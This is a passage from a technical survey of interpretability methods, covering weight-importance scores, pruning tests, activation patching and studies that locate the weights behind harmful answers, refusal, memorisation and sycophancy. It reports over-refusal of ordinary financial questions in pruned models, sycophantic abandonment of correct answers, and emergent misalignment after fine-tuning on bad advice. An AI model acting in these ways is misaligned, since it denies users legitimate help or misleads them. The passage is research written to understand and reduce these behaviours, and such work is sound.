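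Training that mask on the 8B model took 9,600 backward passes, one for each generated answer. With 512 tokens per pass, this would take about 10 minutes at the assumed speed, plus the time to generate the answers. Masks on activations can need less memory. Haider and colleagues' method used 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than earlier circuit-finding methods and ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. *Bypass Back-propagation* (2024) describes learning masks for heads and channels from forward passes alone, which took 1.76 hours on LLaMA-2-7B.

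A gradient score can also narrow the search before mask learning begins. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this on the connections between components of GPT-2 Small. Gradient attribution alone took 4 seconds, and learning a mask alone took 2,921. Discarding connections with low gradient scores before learning the mask cut the total to 1,579 seconds. This combined method recovered a circuit that researchers had mapped by hand with an accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the mask alone and 0.70 for the gradient alone. The cutoff has to be lenient, because some heads that matter only in combination get low gradient scores. The experiment covered one task in one small model.

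### Mixture-of-experts and quantised models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its expert MLPs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore estimates training compute as 6 operations per token for each parameter that the token activates. Memory still depends on the full parameter count. A model with 64 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token, would need about 25 seconds of GPU time for the gradient pass but 512 GB of memory for weights, gradients and totals. Each expert also processes only a fraction of the tokens, so the scores of its weights would be noisier than those of weights that process every token.

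Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the 8B model's weights from 16 GB to 4 GB but leave the 32 GB of score totals unchanged. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) warns that quantisation may also affect pruning behaviour, so scores from a quantised copy may not apply to the original.

### Costs by method

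The times are for the 8B model and 412 examples on one H100, except where the table gives a published figure. Memory excludes activations.

| Method | Passes | Time | Memory | Finest practical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one unit at a time | One forward pass per unit | 2.4 hours for all heads | 16 GB | Head |
| Weight times activation | One forward | 8 seconds | About 16 GB | Weight |
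| Signed weight times gradient | One forward and backward | 25 seconds | 64 GB, or 17 GB for component totals only | Weight |
| Absolute score per example, or empirical Fisher | One forward and backward, with a separate gradient per example | About 37 seconds | 64 GB | Weight |
| Path-integrated gradients, 10 points | Ten forward and backward | 4 minutes | 64 GB, plus at least 16 GB for a second checkpoint | Weight |
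| Second-order score with interactions | Varies by method | 56 hours on four H100s (published, 7B model) | Several GPUs | Weight |
| Learned mask between two checkpoints | 9,600 single-answer forward and backward passes | 10 minutes, plus text generation | About 64 GB | Row of a weight matrix |

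## Testing a set of weights by changing it

An importance score predicts the effect of changing a weight, but the prediction can be badly wrong for a large set of weights. Researchers therefore test a set by changing it and running the model. They can zero the weights, scale them, train them with all others frozen, or move them into another checkpoint.

### Four kinds of intervention

Pruning, which sets the weights to zero, is the most direct test. If it weakens the behaviour but leaves other abilities intact, the behaviour depends on those weights more than the other abilities do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that this kind of result does not show what information a component carries or why the model depends on it.

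The choice of zero also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, which is why many researchers substitute an average. Zero is a more natural choice for a weight, since it means "no connection", but zeroing a weight can still shift an output by a roughly constant amount. If a weight of 0.2 multiplies an input that is always close to 5, zeroing the weight lowers the output by about 1 at every token. Later parts of the model were trained with that constant in place, so removing it could by itself disrupt them.

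Scaling multiplies the selected weights by a factor $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ prunes the weights, and $\alpha = 1$ leaves them unchanged. If the weights support a behaviour, lowering $\alpha$ below 1 should weaken the behaviour, and raising it above 1 should strengthen it, up to a point. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies the factor to the activations of selected neurons just before the MLP's down matrix. This has the same effect as multiplying those neurons' columns of the down matrix by $\alpha$, except that a change to activations can be limited to chosen tokens.

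The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that finding a good scaling factor often takes trial and error. Scaling components that serve several functions can also damage other abilities. Trying many factors makes any set of weights more likely to look useful by chance. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, includes a suitable control that learns the same number of scaling factors for randomly chosen neurons.

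Training only the selected weights shows whether they are enough to learn or unlearn a behaviour, but gives little evidence about whether the model currently uses them for it. In the unlearning experiment of Stoehr and colleagues, training a random 0.1% of weights did not work, so the choice of weights mattered. In other kinds of training, the choice hardly matters. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models on maths and on sorting names. They drew 20 random sets, each with 1% of the weights and almost no overlap between any two. Training nearly all of these sets individually worked as well as training the whole model, or better. Random sets still worked at around 0.05% of the weights, but performance collapsed below about 0.01%.

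*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training only the weights that a previous full training run had changed matches or slightly beats full training. Training random sets of weights can do that too, so the performance is weak evidence that those weights are special. More than 99.9% of the weights in the two trained models were also within 0.0001 of each other, but much of this similarity is automatic, because the frozen weights were the ones that full training had not changed.

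Copying a set of weights from a model that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those weights are enough to produce the behaviour. This requires two checkpoints with the same architecture, usually from before and after some training.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of weights is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it, or keeping only that set, produces the behaviour. Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree, and both depend on the rest of the model.

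*Copying Before Suppression* ran both tests on one attention head in each of three Pythia models. The task was to work out which of two people in a sentence received an object, and early in training the models chose the wrong person more often than chance. Moving the head's fully trained weights into the early checkpoint closed 35 to 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and final models, and raised accuracy to between 69 and 89%. But replacing the same head's output in the final models with its average value still left accuracy at 78, 90 and 99%. The head's weights are therefore enough to reverse the early models' preference on most prompts, but the final models still answer most prompts correctly without them.

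Redundancy is a common reason for such a mismatch. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effect of replacing a component's output and the effect of zeroing it do not limit each other in general, using a construction like this one. A model answers "yes" when the sum of two components' outputs is above 0. On one prompt each component contributes −0.5, for a total of −1, and on another each contributes 1. Replacing either −0.5 with 1 raises the first prompt's total to 0.5 and changes the answer to "yes". Zeroing either component raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer stays "no" and neither component is necessary for it.

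A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to restore it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.2 3B with its instruction-tuned version on answering entirely in capitals. Ablating a few attention heads in the earlier part of the network sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. These heads probably pass on a signal that comes from elsewhere. Ablating some neurons in the early layers also hurt performance, and restoring them recovered much more of it than restoring the heads did.

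They also checked how well a gradient estimate predicts the effect of changing a neuron's weights. The estimated and measured lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared 80% of their neurons in the 3B model, 53% in an 8B model and 49% in a 13B model. Measuring every neuron in the 8B model took more than five days, while the estimate took about five seconds. It makes sense to shortlist neurons with the estimate and then measure their effects.

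Even a perfect ranking of components by their individual effects would not give the smallest set that can reproduce a prediction on its own. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a search typically found eight components, out of 46,080, that could reproduce a prediction with everything else zeroed. The eight components that contributed most to the prediction reproduced it only 7% of the time, and eight random ones never did in 115 attempts. A component stops working when the components that feed it are missing, so the search has to add those back, even if they rank low.

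### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues' study of harmful answers is a pruning test with an unusually full set of controls. They used three instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. In each, they listed the weights with the highest signed scores on 412 harmful answers, removed any that also had high absolute scores on 412 ordinary instructions, and zeroed those left on the list, about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters. In the 8B model, the list initially held the top 0.004%, so removing the overlap must have discarded roughly three quarters of it or more.

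They tested the pruned models on a separate set of harmful requests covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content, under conditions that elicit harmful answers from the intact models. An automatic classifier rated each answer from 0 to 1, giving high ratings only to answers that complied and supplied specific, relevant information. They checked the models' other abilities with 16 standard benchmarks in reasoning, knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following, and had another model rate their answers to everyday instructions.

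Harmfulness fell sharply in all three models. The table shows results for two of them under one of the conditions, on requests from the same collection as the scoring examples.

| | Llama 8B, intact | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B, intact | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Average on reasoning and language tests | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
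| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Other abilities declined slightly. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models had become more cautious and refused requests too often.

More frequent refusal could also explain the fall in harmful answers, so Orgad and colleagues repeated the tests on models that could not refuse. Harmfulness still fell, though by less than the table might suggest. On the separate collection, the 8B model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B model scored 0.13 and the pruned 32B model 0.46. These pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Their answers to trivia questions were as coherent as before, which suggests that the breakdown was specific to harmful requests.

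In five further kinds of test, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%. In one of these, the pruned 8B model scored slightly higher than the intact one at an intermediate setting, 0.245 against 0.218. The effect is large and fairly general, but some harmful ability survives the pruning.

### Random weights and next-ranked weights

Zeroing tens of thousands of weights might do damage whichever weights they are. To rule this out, Orgad and colleagues used the matched random control mentioned earlier. Within each matrix, they sorted the selected weights into 20 bins by absolute size, then drew the same number of unselected weights from each bin's size range. They did not match rows or neurons, because the way the selected weights cluster there could be part of why they matter.

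Removing the matched random weights had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. The number of selected weights, their size and the matrices they are in therefore cannot explain the effect of removing them. This is still a weak control, because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter.

They drew three random sets for each model. If a selected set has a larger effect than all $N$ random sets, the smallest p-value the comparison can support is $1/(N+1)$, or 1/4 for three sets. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used 320 random sets of neurons for each of 16 concepts, which allows a p-value of 1/321. By the end of training, the selected neurons for eight of the concepts had a larger effect than every random set. A few random sets happened to include crucial neurons and did far more damage than the rest. Three draws would probably miss such sets. The difference in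 the harmful-answer study is large enough for three draws to support its main conclusion, but three are too few to estimate well how often a random set would do serious harm.

A stricter comparison keeps the selected weights and removes the ones ranked just below them. Removing these next-ranked weights also reduced harmfulness, but consistently less than removing the selected ones, and the difference was wider in larger models and under more demanding conditions. In the 8B model the difference was modest, and removing the next-ranked weights hurt instruction following more. In the two Qwen models, removing them did less damage to other abilities but had a much smaller effect on harmful answers. The order of the ranking is therefore informative near the top. The result also shows that importance declines gradually, with no sharp drop where the selected set ends.

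### Putting factual knowledge through the same procedure

Orgad and colleagues tested whether this method would isolate whatever ability it was applied to. They scored weights on each model's answers to 1,000 trivia questions, subtracted a comparison set as before, and removed weights at many different thresholds. This time the method did not produce a clean separation. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion in all three models.

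They conclude that separability is a property of harmful answering and not something the method produces for every target. The control supports this, but the harmfulness classifier gives higher scores to specific and relevant information, so a model that loses factual knowledge should score lower even if the two abilities use entirely different weights. Checking whether grammar or simple coding survived the removal of factual weights would have been a cleaner test.

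### Comparing models at equal cost

Comparing different models at a single sparsity level can mislead, since one may lose more of the target behaviour only because pruning to that level damages it more in general. Orgad and colleagues therefore pruned each model at many sparsity levels and plotted harmfulness against trivia accuracy. Harmfulness drops steeply before accuracy moves much if the target weights are separable, whereas the two decline together if the weights are entangled.

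The curves allow models to be compared at the same loss of trivia accuracy. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness that each model reached while losing at most five percentage points of that accuracy. An aligned model here is one further trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Pretrained | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
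| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |

Alignment training seems to make a great difference in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Orgad and colleagues' explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of refusal. Before any pruning, the pretrained Qwen models refused, or at least added warnings, in 40 to 48% of cases, compared with 19% for pretrained Llama. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the evidence for a clean contrast comes largely from the other model families.

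The best evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. For the same drop in accuracy, the reduction was 37.1% after initial pretraining, 70.4% at the end of pretraining, and 82.4% after training on example answers. It reached 98.0% after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers, and 99.1% after reinforcement learning.

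Much of the early progress came because pruning made the models refuse more. When the models could not refuse, and the limit on lost accuracy was loosened to ten points, the reduction was only 38.5% after training on example answers, then 94.1% after preference training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training, reached 39.7% in the same test. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment first adds a tendency to refuse and later gathers the weights behind harmful answers into a smaller, more separable set. They acknowledge that nobody has yet separated the effect of alignment from that of further training in general. These percentages are best cases, since each comes from the best of many settings, measured on the validation requests.

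Separability also increased with model size. In the Qwen family, the 1.5B model showed none, and the 7B model lost a good deal of general ability.

### Transfer between harm types

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harm share weights. They selected weights using one category of harmful request, pruned them, and tested the model on another category. They removed any request that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data when the categories were malware and privacy. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others, including pairs as different as malware and hate speech.

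The selected sets also overlapped. Layer by layer, the sets for two harm categories consistently overlapped more than the sets for a harm category and trivia, whose overlap was close to zero. Subtracting general-purpose weights probably lowers all of these overlaps, so the near-zero figure is weak evidence by itself. The difference between the two kinds of pair is stronger evidence, and the transfer results are consistent with it.

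### Pruning before the behaviour exists

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. They scored the original model's weights on a fine-tuned copy's answers and zeroed the selected weights in the original. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice to take up dangerous sports, and asked it open-ended questions. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was badly aligned, coherent and outside the topic of the training data.

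Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and on every training topic. The pruned models still learned to give the narrow bad advice, and a judge model rated it about as strong as the unpruned models' advice. In most cases, pruning weights selected using one topic also reduced emergent misalignment when the training data was about another. Matched random weights had no such effect when pruned, and pruning the weights behind harmful answers helped only occasionally, so the two problems seem largely distinct. Pruning sometimes harmed the models' other abilities more than in the main experiment. For instance, pruning for the sports data significantly reduced the 14B model's coding scores.

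The main experiment removed weights that already supported a behaviour. Here the behaviour did not yet exist, so the test shows that fine-tuning relies on certain weights to spread bad behaviour beyond its topic.

### Side effects near the target

Broad benchmarks can miss damage to abilities that closely resemble the target. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as ones about insider trading, so Orgad and colleagues also asked their models ordinary financial questions. They found problems that the 16 standard benchmarks had given little sign of. Pruning raised the Llama model's refusals from 2.3% to 70.1% and cut its full answers from 86.4% to 12.1%. The pruned Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14B model apologised in 73.0% of its answers and the 32B model in 45.9%, and both usually went on to answer the question.

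The same caution applies to the claim that pruned models can no longer write harmful content but still understand it. Pruning also impaired understanding, though much less than generation. The pruned models refused almost every request to explain why something is harmful, so the researchers had to bypass these refusals before measuring anything. The explanations were then somewhat worse than before pruning, with scores dropping from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen 14B. Llama still recognised every harmful request, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%.

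After the weights behind refusal were pruned, the model rarely refused but could still produce harmful writing. This double dissociation is stronger evidence than either result alone. If harmful writing were a fragile ability that any damage would disrupt, pruning for refusal should have disrupted it too.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) later used the method to look for the weights that make a model abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it. Zeroing just 1,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced this tendency, including on new questions and new forms of pressure, and barely changed benchmark scores. By the usual standards, this isolated sycophancy, but zeroing the weights also had a side effect that matters even more for interpretation.

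They then tested what the models did when an expert, a textbook or a software tool contradicted them. Here too, the pruned models were less likely to change their answers, even when the source was right. Neither the target examples nor the comparison set had included such cases. The weights evidently support a broader, often useful tendency to revise answers given new information. The models could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost all sensitivity to context.

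Shapira and colleagues also selected weights using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of these weights were among the 1,000 for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new samples of examples, 70 to 85% of the weights stayed the same. A selection based on factual questions shared far fewer weights with the sycophancy set. Such reruns are useful in any comparison of weight sets because they show how much overlap to expect when the behaviour is identical.

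### What pruning leaves behind

Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they identify are necessary for the behaviour, but explicitly do not claim that they are sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights collapses. Moving the weights into a model that lacks the behaviour would be a fairer test of sufficiency, but such a model is hard to find because pretrained models can already write harmful answers.

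Even the claim of necessity applies only to the pruned model before any further training. When Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, much of the ability returned. So few examples could not have taught the underlying knowledge from scratch, so much of it must have survived pruning. The recovery was incomplete, however. Some answers had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content, and the harmfulness classifier often rated them nearly as high as answers with usable content. When a judge model rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, the retrained pruned models scored lower than intact models given the same training.

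## Comparing a weight map with evidence from activations

Experiments on activations can check a weight map. If the map marks a head as important for a behaviour, changing what that head computes should change the behaviour. Some activation scores provide a weaker check because they use the same gradients as the weight scores and tend to share their errors.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in the detail under study. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use one prompt that names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and another that does the same for Beijing. The experiment has three runs:

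1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and measure the loss on "Spain".
3. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored value, and measure the loss again.

If $M$ is the metric (here the loss) and $h$ is the component's activation, the effect of patching is

$$I(h) = M(\text{Barcelona prompt},\ h \leftarrow h_{\text{Beijing}}) - M(\text{Barcelona prompt}).$$

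A large rise in the loss means that the component carries information that differs between the two prompts. Patching preserves information that the prompts share. For example, if a head signals "a country's name comes next" on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, although zeroing it could make the answer wrong.

Researchers also run the experiment in reverse, putting a Barcelona activation into the Beijing run to test whether it is enough to bring back "Spain". The two experiments can give different results because the first tests whether the activation is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient.

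Each component needs its own forward pass, or one pass per token if the researcher wants to know where in the prompt the component matters. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-token pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

$$\hat{I}(h) = (h_{\text{Beijing}} - h_{\text{Barcelona}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}.$$

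Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass on the Barcelona prompt gives the gradients. Like weight times gradient, this is a linear estimate, but of the effect of changing an activation to its value on the other prompt rather than setting a weight to zero.

Kramár and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of actual patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried. Researchers can catch false positives by actually patching the top-ranked components. False negatives, important components with low estimates, are harder to catch, and Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes.

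The first cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, giving the first a share of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and raises a logit difference by three times that share. On the original prompt, $x = 6$, and substituting the query from the other prompt changes it to −2. The share falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the true drop in the logit difference is 2.63. The gradient gives an estimate of only 0.06 because the curve is nearly flat at $x = 6$.

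Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention pattern with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. In the example, this gives exactly 2.63. Correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

Cancellation can also cause false negatives. A component affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. An estimate that gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking.

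The remedy, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by 11, the number of layers minus one, which gives 0.10. This matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, but it is large enough to put the component back in the ranking.

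Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as this explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so it matters less when a study averages over many pairs. For such studies, they recommend only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

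Researchers can also check for remaining false negatives by patching random subsets of the low-ranked components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If the components' effects roughly add up, this comparison puts an upper limit on what the ranking has missed.

Activation patching can also miss components that matter. Later components sometimes compensate for a patched one, which hides its contribution. A head that responds to only one name may matter greatly on one prompt but hardly at all on average.

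### Which comparisons are independent

A weight's gradient is the gradient at its matrix's output times the matrix's input. Maps of weight gradients and activation gradients therefore involve mostly the same calculations, so their agreement is weak evidence. In some cases they must agree. For example, the signed sum of weight times gradient over a head's output weights equals the head's output times the gradient at that output. Attribution patching with a replacement value of zero gives the same quantity with the opposite sign.

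Attribution patching with a second prompt is partly independent of the weight map because the difference between the prompts adds new information, but it relies on the same gradients. In the saturated head, the query weights and the query activation both get scores near zero, so the two maps agree even though both are wrong.

Activation patching uses no gradients, so its errors have different causes. Attention patterns also come from the forward pass alone, but they show only which tokens a head attends to, not whether its output matters.

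Zeroing all of a head's output weights is the same intervention as zeroing the head's output at every token, so the results must match and doing both adds no evidence.

### A procedure for the comparison

A fair comparison has to remove every difference between the two maps except the method:

1. Use the same examples and metric for both. If patching measures a logit difference on 200 prompts, compute the weight scores from that logit difference on those prompts.
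2. Use the same components. A weight acts at every token, so patch each component at all tokens together.
3. Make each map twice, from separate halves of the examples. If two weight maps correlate at only 0.6, nobody should expect a correlation of 0.9 between a weight map and a patching map.
4. Compute the rank correlation over all components and count how many of the top components the maps share.
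5. Ablate the components on which the maps disagree, along with a few that both rank low.

Here is an example with six heads:

| Head | Rank on weight map | Rank by patching | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 9 |

With $n$ heads and rank differences $d$, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{6 \times 35} = 0.43.$$

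The maps share two of their top three heads, but two random lists would share 1.5 on average. The overlap is more informative in a real model with, for example, 144 heads, where two random top-ten lists would share only 0.7 on average. Both the overlap and the correlation are worth reporting, because most heads in a large model have tiny effects whose order is mostly noise, which lowers the correlation even when the maps agree about the important heads.

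Heads C and F are the ones to ablate. If zeroing C damages the behaviour, C may do the same thing on both prompts, which patching can't detect. If zeroing C has no effect, the weight score was wrong. If zeroing F damages the behaviour, the gradient didn't capture F's effect, perhaps because of saturation.

Weight scores are meant to predict the effect of zeroing, so this test favours the weight map. Replacing each head's output with its average over the examples is a useful second test.

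### How far activation methods agree

Patching is a good standard of comparison only if different activation methods give similar answers. In the benchmark comparison by Arora and colleagues, several methods gave rankings close to that of Matryoshka Attribution: patching components one at a time, older learned masks, a form of relevance propagation, and Expected Gradients. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to Matryoshka Attribution but ranked MLP blocks differently.

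This fits a warning from Kramár and colleagues that attribution patching may do worse on large components, where replacing the activation is a bigger change and a linear approximation is less accurate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation for MLP blocks was near zero.

If a weight map and attribution patching disagree about an MLP block, the patching estimate may be wrong. Models have few MLP blocks (Llama 3.1 8B has 32), so it takes little time to patch each one directly instead of estimating its effect. For heads, the choice of activation method seems to matter less. Even when the activation methods agree, they may share an error, because they all depend on the same pairs of prompts.

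### Locating refusal and harmful answers by layer

A coarser way to compare weights with activations is to check only whether both point to the same layers. Orgad and colleagues took the weights whose removal disrupts a behaviour and searched for a short run of consecutive layers where removing only the ones in those layers would have the same effect. They counted a run as successful if this brought the harmfulness score within 0.05 of the score after removing the weights from every layer, and as compact if it covered at most a quarter of the model.

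They searched by halving the model. If the weights in one half were enough, they split that half again, then trimmed the remaining range one layer at a time. If neither half was enough, they tried every run of layers half the length of the model.

The table gives the harmfulness scores, with layers numbered from 0. In the refusal tests, a high score means that the model no longer refuses. The tests of harmful answers used models that could not refuse, so a low score there means that the model has lost the ability to write such answers.

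| Model | Refusal: range found | Score, range / all layers | Harmful answers: best half | Score, half / all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (32 layers) | 11–15 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 2–17 | 0.32 / 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B (48 layers) | 24–29 | 0.72 / 0.67 | 15–38 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| Qwen 32B (64 layers) | 40–46 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 32–63 | 0.62 / 0.46 |

Five to seven layers were enough to remove refusal. Pruning in half the layers was enough to remove harmful answers only in Llama. Even there, pruning in a run of eight consecutive layers within that half had much less effect, and the most effective run lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61.

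Orgad and colleagues note that the refusal ranges agree with activation studies by Arditi and colleagues (2024), which placed refusal in the intermediate layers. They compared the ranges with published results rather than testing both methods on the same examples and metric. The agreement is still useful because the activation studies did not depend on these weight scores.

The contrast between the two behaviours may partly reflect how many weights were selected for each. The refusal weights came from the method of Wei and colleagues, which selects far more weights than Orgad and colleagues' own method of removing refusal. Even five layers therefore contain a very large number of refusal weights, while the whole set for harmful answers is tiny. Repeating the search with sets of similar size would show how much this difference matters.

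The result also shows only that damaging a few layers is enough to disable refusal. It doesn't show what those layers compute or that the other layers play no part.

### The memorisation study

Stoehr and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence about one attention head, head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M, whose value matrix stood out on their gradient map. Of 13,450 paragraphs, the model had memorised 442, and on another 12,422 it made a mistake within the first 11 tokens of the continuation.

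They made separate maps from 50 paragraphs of each group. More of the gradient was in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs than for non-memorised ones, and partly memorised paragraphs fell in between. They then examined head 2 in other ways.

| Evidence | Result | Independent of the weight gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation gradients | Large for this head at distinctive words | No, they share the backward pass |
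| Attention pattern | The head draws mostly on rare tokens | Yes, but it shows no effect on the output |
| Training the top 0.1% of weights | Removed memorised text | No, the gradients chose the weights |
| Activation patching | Pointed to other components | Yes, but with another metric and other tokens |

For the attention pattern, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 tokens of each opening by how often they occur in the collection of paragraphs, then added up the attention each head gave to each rank when the model produced its first new token. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97. The researchers suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

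The correlation is striking, but it is between totals for up to 50 ranks, which average out most of the variation between individual tokens. The totals also cover the whole collection, in which memorised paragraphs are a small minority, so the head favours rare tokens in general. That would make it useful for many things besides recognising a paragraph.

The patching experiment paired each memorised paragraph with a copy that differed by one token. Stoehr and colleagues patched activations only at the changed token, and measured the loss only at the first output token that the change affected. Their weight map used the loss on all 50 output tokens, and its gradients combined the effects at every position. The maps could differ for any of these reasons, so the patching result neither confirms nor refutes the role of head 2.

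The choice of token could explain much of the difference. When Stoehr and colleagues computed activation gradients at just those two tokens, they found large values in the queries and keys of layer 2. They also summarise their evidence inconsistently, writing in one place that patching pointed to other components and in another that their different methods pointed to similar ones.

### What the unlearning result proves

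Training only the top 0.1% of weights succeeded where training a random 0.1% failed. This may not be strong confirmation of the map, because Stoehr and colleagues chose the top weights by the gradient of the same objective that they then trained on.

They used Adam, whose first step moves every trained weight by about the same distance, the learning rate $\eta$. The objective therefore falls by about

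$$\eta \sum_i |g_i|,$$

where the sum runs over the weights being trained. No other set of the same size has a larger sum. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, one with a gradient of 5 and the rest with gradients of 0.1. Training the top 0.1% lowers the objective by $5\eta$ on the first step, and training a randomly chosen weight usually lowers it by $0.1\eta$. This would be true wherever the model stored the text. With only ten training steps, the failure of the random weights is close to what the selection rule guarantees.

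The comparison with full training is better evidence. In the example, training all the weights would lower the objective by about $105\eta$, yet in the real experiment training only the small set worked better. The learning rate could be part of the explanation, because a rate that suits 0.1% of the weights may be too high when all of them are trained. Tuning the rate separately for each condition would show whether it is. The small set did only about as well as full training when the aim was to replace the memorised text with an alternative.

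Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can prove little about where a behaviour is localized. To make Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, answer more truthfully, they selected the 16 heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads worked far better than doing the same to 16 random heads.

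They then used training to find the best possible edit at each location. Training on the selected heads now worked about as well as training across all the heads, but training on the random sets often did too, so this result is not strong evidence for localisation. They also tried 24 single heads drawn at random. Five matched the result from all the heads, and none of those five had been good at predicting truthfulness.

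Random weights failed in the memorisation study, so location probably mattered more there. Reciting an exact passage is also a much narrower behaviour than truthfulness. Still, a random 0.1% is a weak control because most of its weights have small gradients. A better control would train the next-ranked 0.1%, or the same number of weights in another head, with a suitable learning rate and as many steps as needed. If training those weights also erased the text cleanly, the unlearning result would be little evidence of where the model stores it.

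### Whether localisation shows where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate a fact in a model. In a prompt about the Space Needle's location, adding random noise to the name "Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Causal tracing then restores the original MLP activations at one token, in five neighbouring layers at a time, and measures what fraction of the lost probability returns. If restoring a group of layers raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

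They then used ROME, which changes the second matrix of a single MLP, to replace each fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. If tracing showed where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

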